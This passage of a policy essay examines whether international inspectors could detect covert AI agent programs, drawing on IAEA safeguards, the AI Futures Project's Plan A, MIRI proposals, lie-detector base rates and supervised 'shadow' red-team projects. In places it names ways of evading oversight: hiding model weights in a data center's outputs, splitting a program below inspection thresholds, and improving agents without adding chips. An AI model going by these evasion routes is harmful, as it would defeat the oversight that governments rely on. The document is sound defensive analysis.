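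In the data centers that Alexander describes, guards search people for drives, and the outgoing connection is so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. At 10 kilobits per second, for example, a terabyte takes 25 years. But a data center that serves millions of people has to send data out much faster than that, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had hidden pieces of the model in its answers. These measures don't help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

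The IAEA plans its inspections around how long a violator would need to turn stolen nuclear material into a weapon. Inspectors who discover a theft within a month may still be in time to prevent the bomb. Someone who has an agent's software ready can start it as soon as the inspectors leave, so inspectors have no comparable time to intervene and must detect the agent while it is running or find evidence afterwards.

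A data center's traffic leaves a reliable history only if inspectors installed recorders beforehand, unlike uranium, which leaves particles whether or not a government wants it to. With recorders in place, inspectors might know more than a nuclear inspector could, because a log can contain every input and output. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret data and report only its conclusion, although this depends on favorable progress in AI.

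The comparison is most useful to an inspectorate that wants to know where the chips are. It is less useful for finding out what those chips are doing, and much less useful for detecting an agent on a computer that nobody monitors.

### How much confidence is achievable?

The people who have thought most about hidden AI projects disagree about how confident anyone could be that none exist. Most of them discuss projects to build superintelligence, so some of their arguments don't apply to AI agents.

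A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that, in the plan's scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The member attributed this to improved technology, including lie detectors and ways for AI to audit data without exposing private information, but added that inspectors would very likely detect a project of the size in the scenario even without this technology, though the team is less sure of this. That project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

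*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. It lists open questions, such as whether governments could tell early on if they were able to prevent the theft of model weights. It also calls for work on equipment that would restrict existing data centers to inference, meaning running models that are already trained. This could be a strong barrier to secret training, but agents run by inference, so a restricted data center could still host thousands of them.

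The estimate for a project with 500,000 chips is of little use for judging a team with 16. Lie detectors might apply better to small teams, because they test people rather than machines. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might improve interviews, but warn that people could abuse it.

Even a very good lie detector would be much more useful for finding a government program than an unknown private team. Suppose a detector caught 99% of liars and wrongly flagged 1% of honest people. To look for a government program, inspectors could question the 500 officials and scientists most likely to know about it. They would wrongly flag about five people and could investigate each of them. To look for an unknown private team of five, they might have to question 5 million people with some technical knowledge of AI, and they would flag about 50,000 innocent people along with the team.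 Two more rounds of testing would reduce the 50,000 to about five if errors were independent, but an honest person who is nervous in the first test will probably be nervous in the third. Questioning millions of people about their private computing would also be a drastic step for any free country.

The MIRI researcher puts more weight on political will. The researcher thinks that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept invasive inspections, spend billions of dollars on better ones, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not show it was complying. The researcher therefore thinks the important question is whether the measures would work if governments adopted them, and is optimistic that they would. The researcher is more cautiously optimistic about restricting research. MIRI has proposed banning certain kinds of AI research,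 but has not yet defined them precisely or settled on a way to check for them.

Determined governments could get inspectors into more data centers, and Scher and Thiergart are hopeful for similar reasons. But governments may not be as determined to enforce a tools-only rule. A leader might risk a war to stop superintelligence, but not to stop a company from secretly using an agent to do its accounts. Access also has diminishing returns. Once inspectors have entered every data center, they would have to search homes and offices, where each search covers a tiny fraction of the places an agent could be.

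A reader of MIRI's proposal asked how it would stop a drug cartel from starting its own superintelligence project. A co-author answered that few people have the expertise and that governments could deny a cartel chips, as they try to deny terrorists the materials for weapons of mass destruction. That answer is reasonable for superintelligence, but a cartel that only wanted an agent could use a permitted model without needing scarce chips or rare expertise.

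Other critics doubt that governments could agree on what the evidence showed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on radar that can detect missile launches. Both sides know what the signal means, and each knows that the other knows. The critic expects the AI equivalent to be a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes beyond negotiation and threats between the two presidents. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the current situation, and invited better proposals.

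The objection would apply at least as strongly to agents, because experts would have to agree on whether a system had goals or too little supervision. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.02, an inspectorate that checked 100 countries a year would raise about two false alarms annually, and governments might eventually start to ignore its alarms.

Another critic of Plan A argues that the plan would make cheating visible, but someone would still have to decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error or a hidden project. In the plan's own examples of how it might fail, the monitoring works and officials explain the warnings away. The same problem would arise with AI agents. Publishing grounds for withdrawal in advance would make it harder for officials to dismiss warnings, but they could still argue about whether an event met the conditions.

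There is also disagreement about how much progress a secret project could make through research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. The AI Futures Project admits that it doesn't know how much progress would slow if researchers could not run large experiments. Under a tools-only rule, a team that discovered how to get much better planning out of a small model could improve its agents without adding chips, and inspectors who counted chips would see no change.

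The optimists may well be right that inspectors could become very confident about large computing projects if governments gave them the access they needed. So far, nobody has offered a comparable argument for small agent programs, and the technologies that might support one do not yet exist.

### When inspectors can exclude only large programs

An inspectorate in this position should publish separate findings for large and small programs, under different names, as the IAEA does for declared material and for all material. It could issue the finding on large programs each year and decline to issue the one on small programs. Combining them into one statement about "covert agent programs" would make readers more confident about small programs than the evidence justifies.

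A statement of confidence could also try to establish what a small program could do. That depends partly on computing power. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that an intelligence explosion would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applied to each further tenfold cut, which the post does not claim, a project with a thousandth of the computing power would be about 200 times slower. A team with 16 chips would have little chance of overtaking the world's leading developers and could not run thousands of agents at once.

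A small covert program might still do serious damage, because the damage would depend largely on the best model the team could get, and someone else may have paid to train that model. A few agents that are good at breaking into computers might be enough to shut down a hospital. An inspectorate that described small programs as harmless one year might have to revise that judgment the next, if a better permitted model came out.

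To find out, international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only the resources a covert one might have, a suggestion the MIRI researcher describes with mixed feelings. The authorities would be doing the dangerous research themselves, but the researcher sees a resemblance to the way security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. For a tools-only rule, the experiment could be much smaller. The inspectorate could give several five-person teams 16 chips each, the best permitted models and a copy of a hospital's network with no connection to the outside world. The rule would need to exempt these teams.

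If even one team succeeded, governments would know that small programs could do this kind of damage, but they would learn less if every team failed. Ten failures out of ten would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of similar teams succeeding. Real violators might also be more skilled than the volunteers or have more time.

A state might try to stay below the threshold by dividing a large program into many small ones. The inspectorate should therefore count everything that one organization directs as a single program. Dividing the work also gives inspectors more chances to detect part of it. Discovering even one team out of 50 would be reason enough to withdraw the finding that no covert program exists.

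For small programs, the inspectorate may also do better to report how common violations are than to claim that there are none. By the rule of three, 300 clean audits of randomly chosen companies would put the rate below about 1%. If 50,000 companies used licensed models, as many as 500 could still be breaking the rule, and governments could decide whether to tolerate that, much as they tolerate some tax evasion. They would need a separate finding for people outside the licensing system, because the audits could not have selected them.

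If a single small agent could cause a catastrophe, neither a low rate of violations nor a finding that excluded only large programs would be good enough. Governments would then have to consider restricting the tools themselves, for example by refusing to license models that are easy to turn into capable agents. Such restrictions would make compliance much more burdensome, and they would work only for models whose weights were not already circulating.
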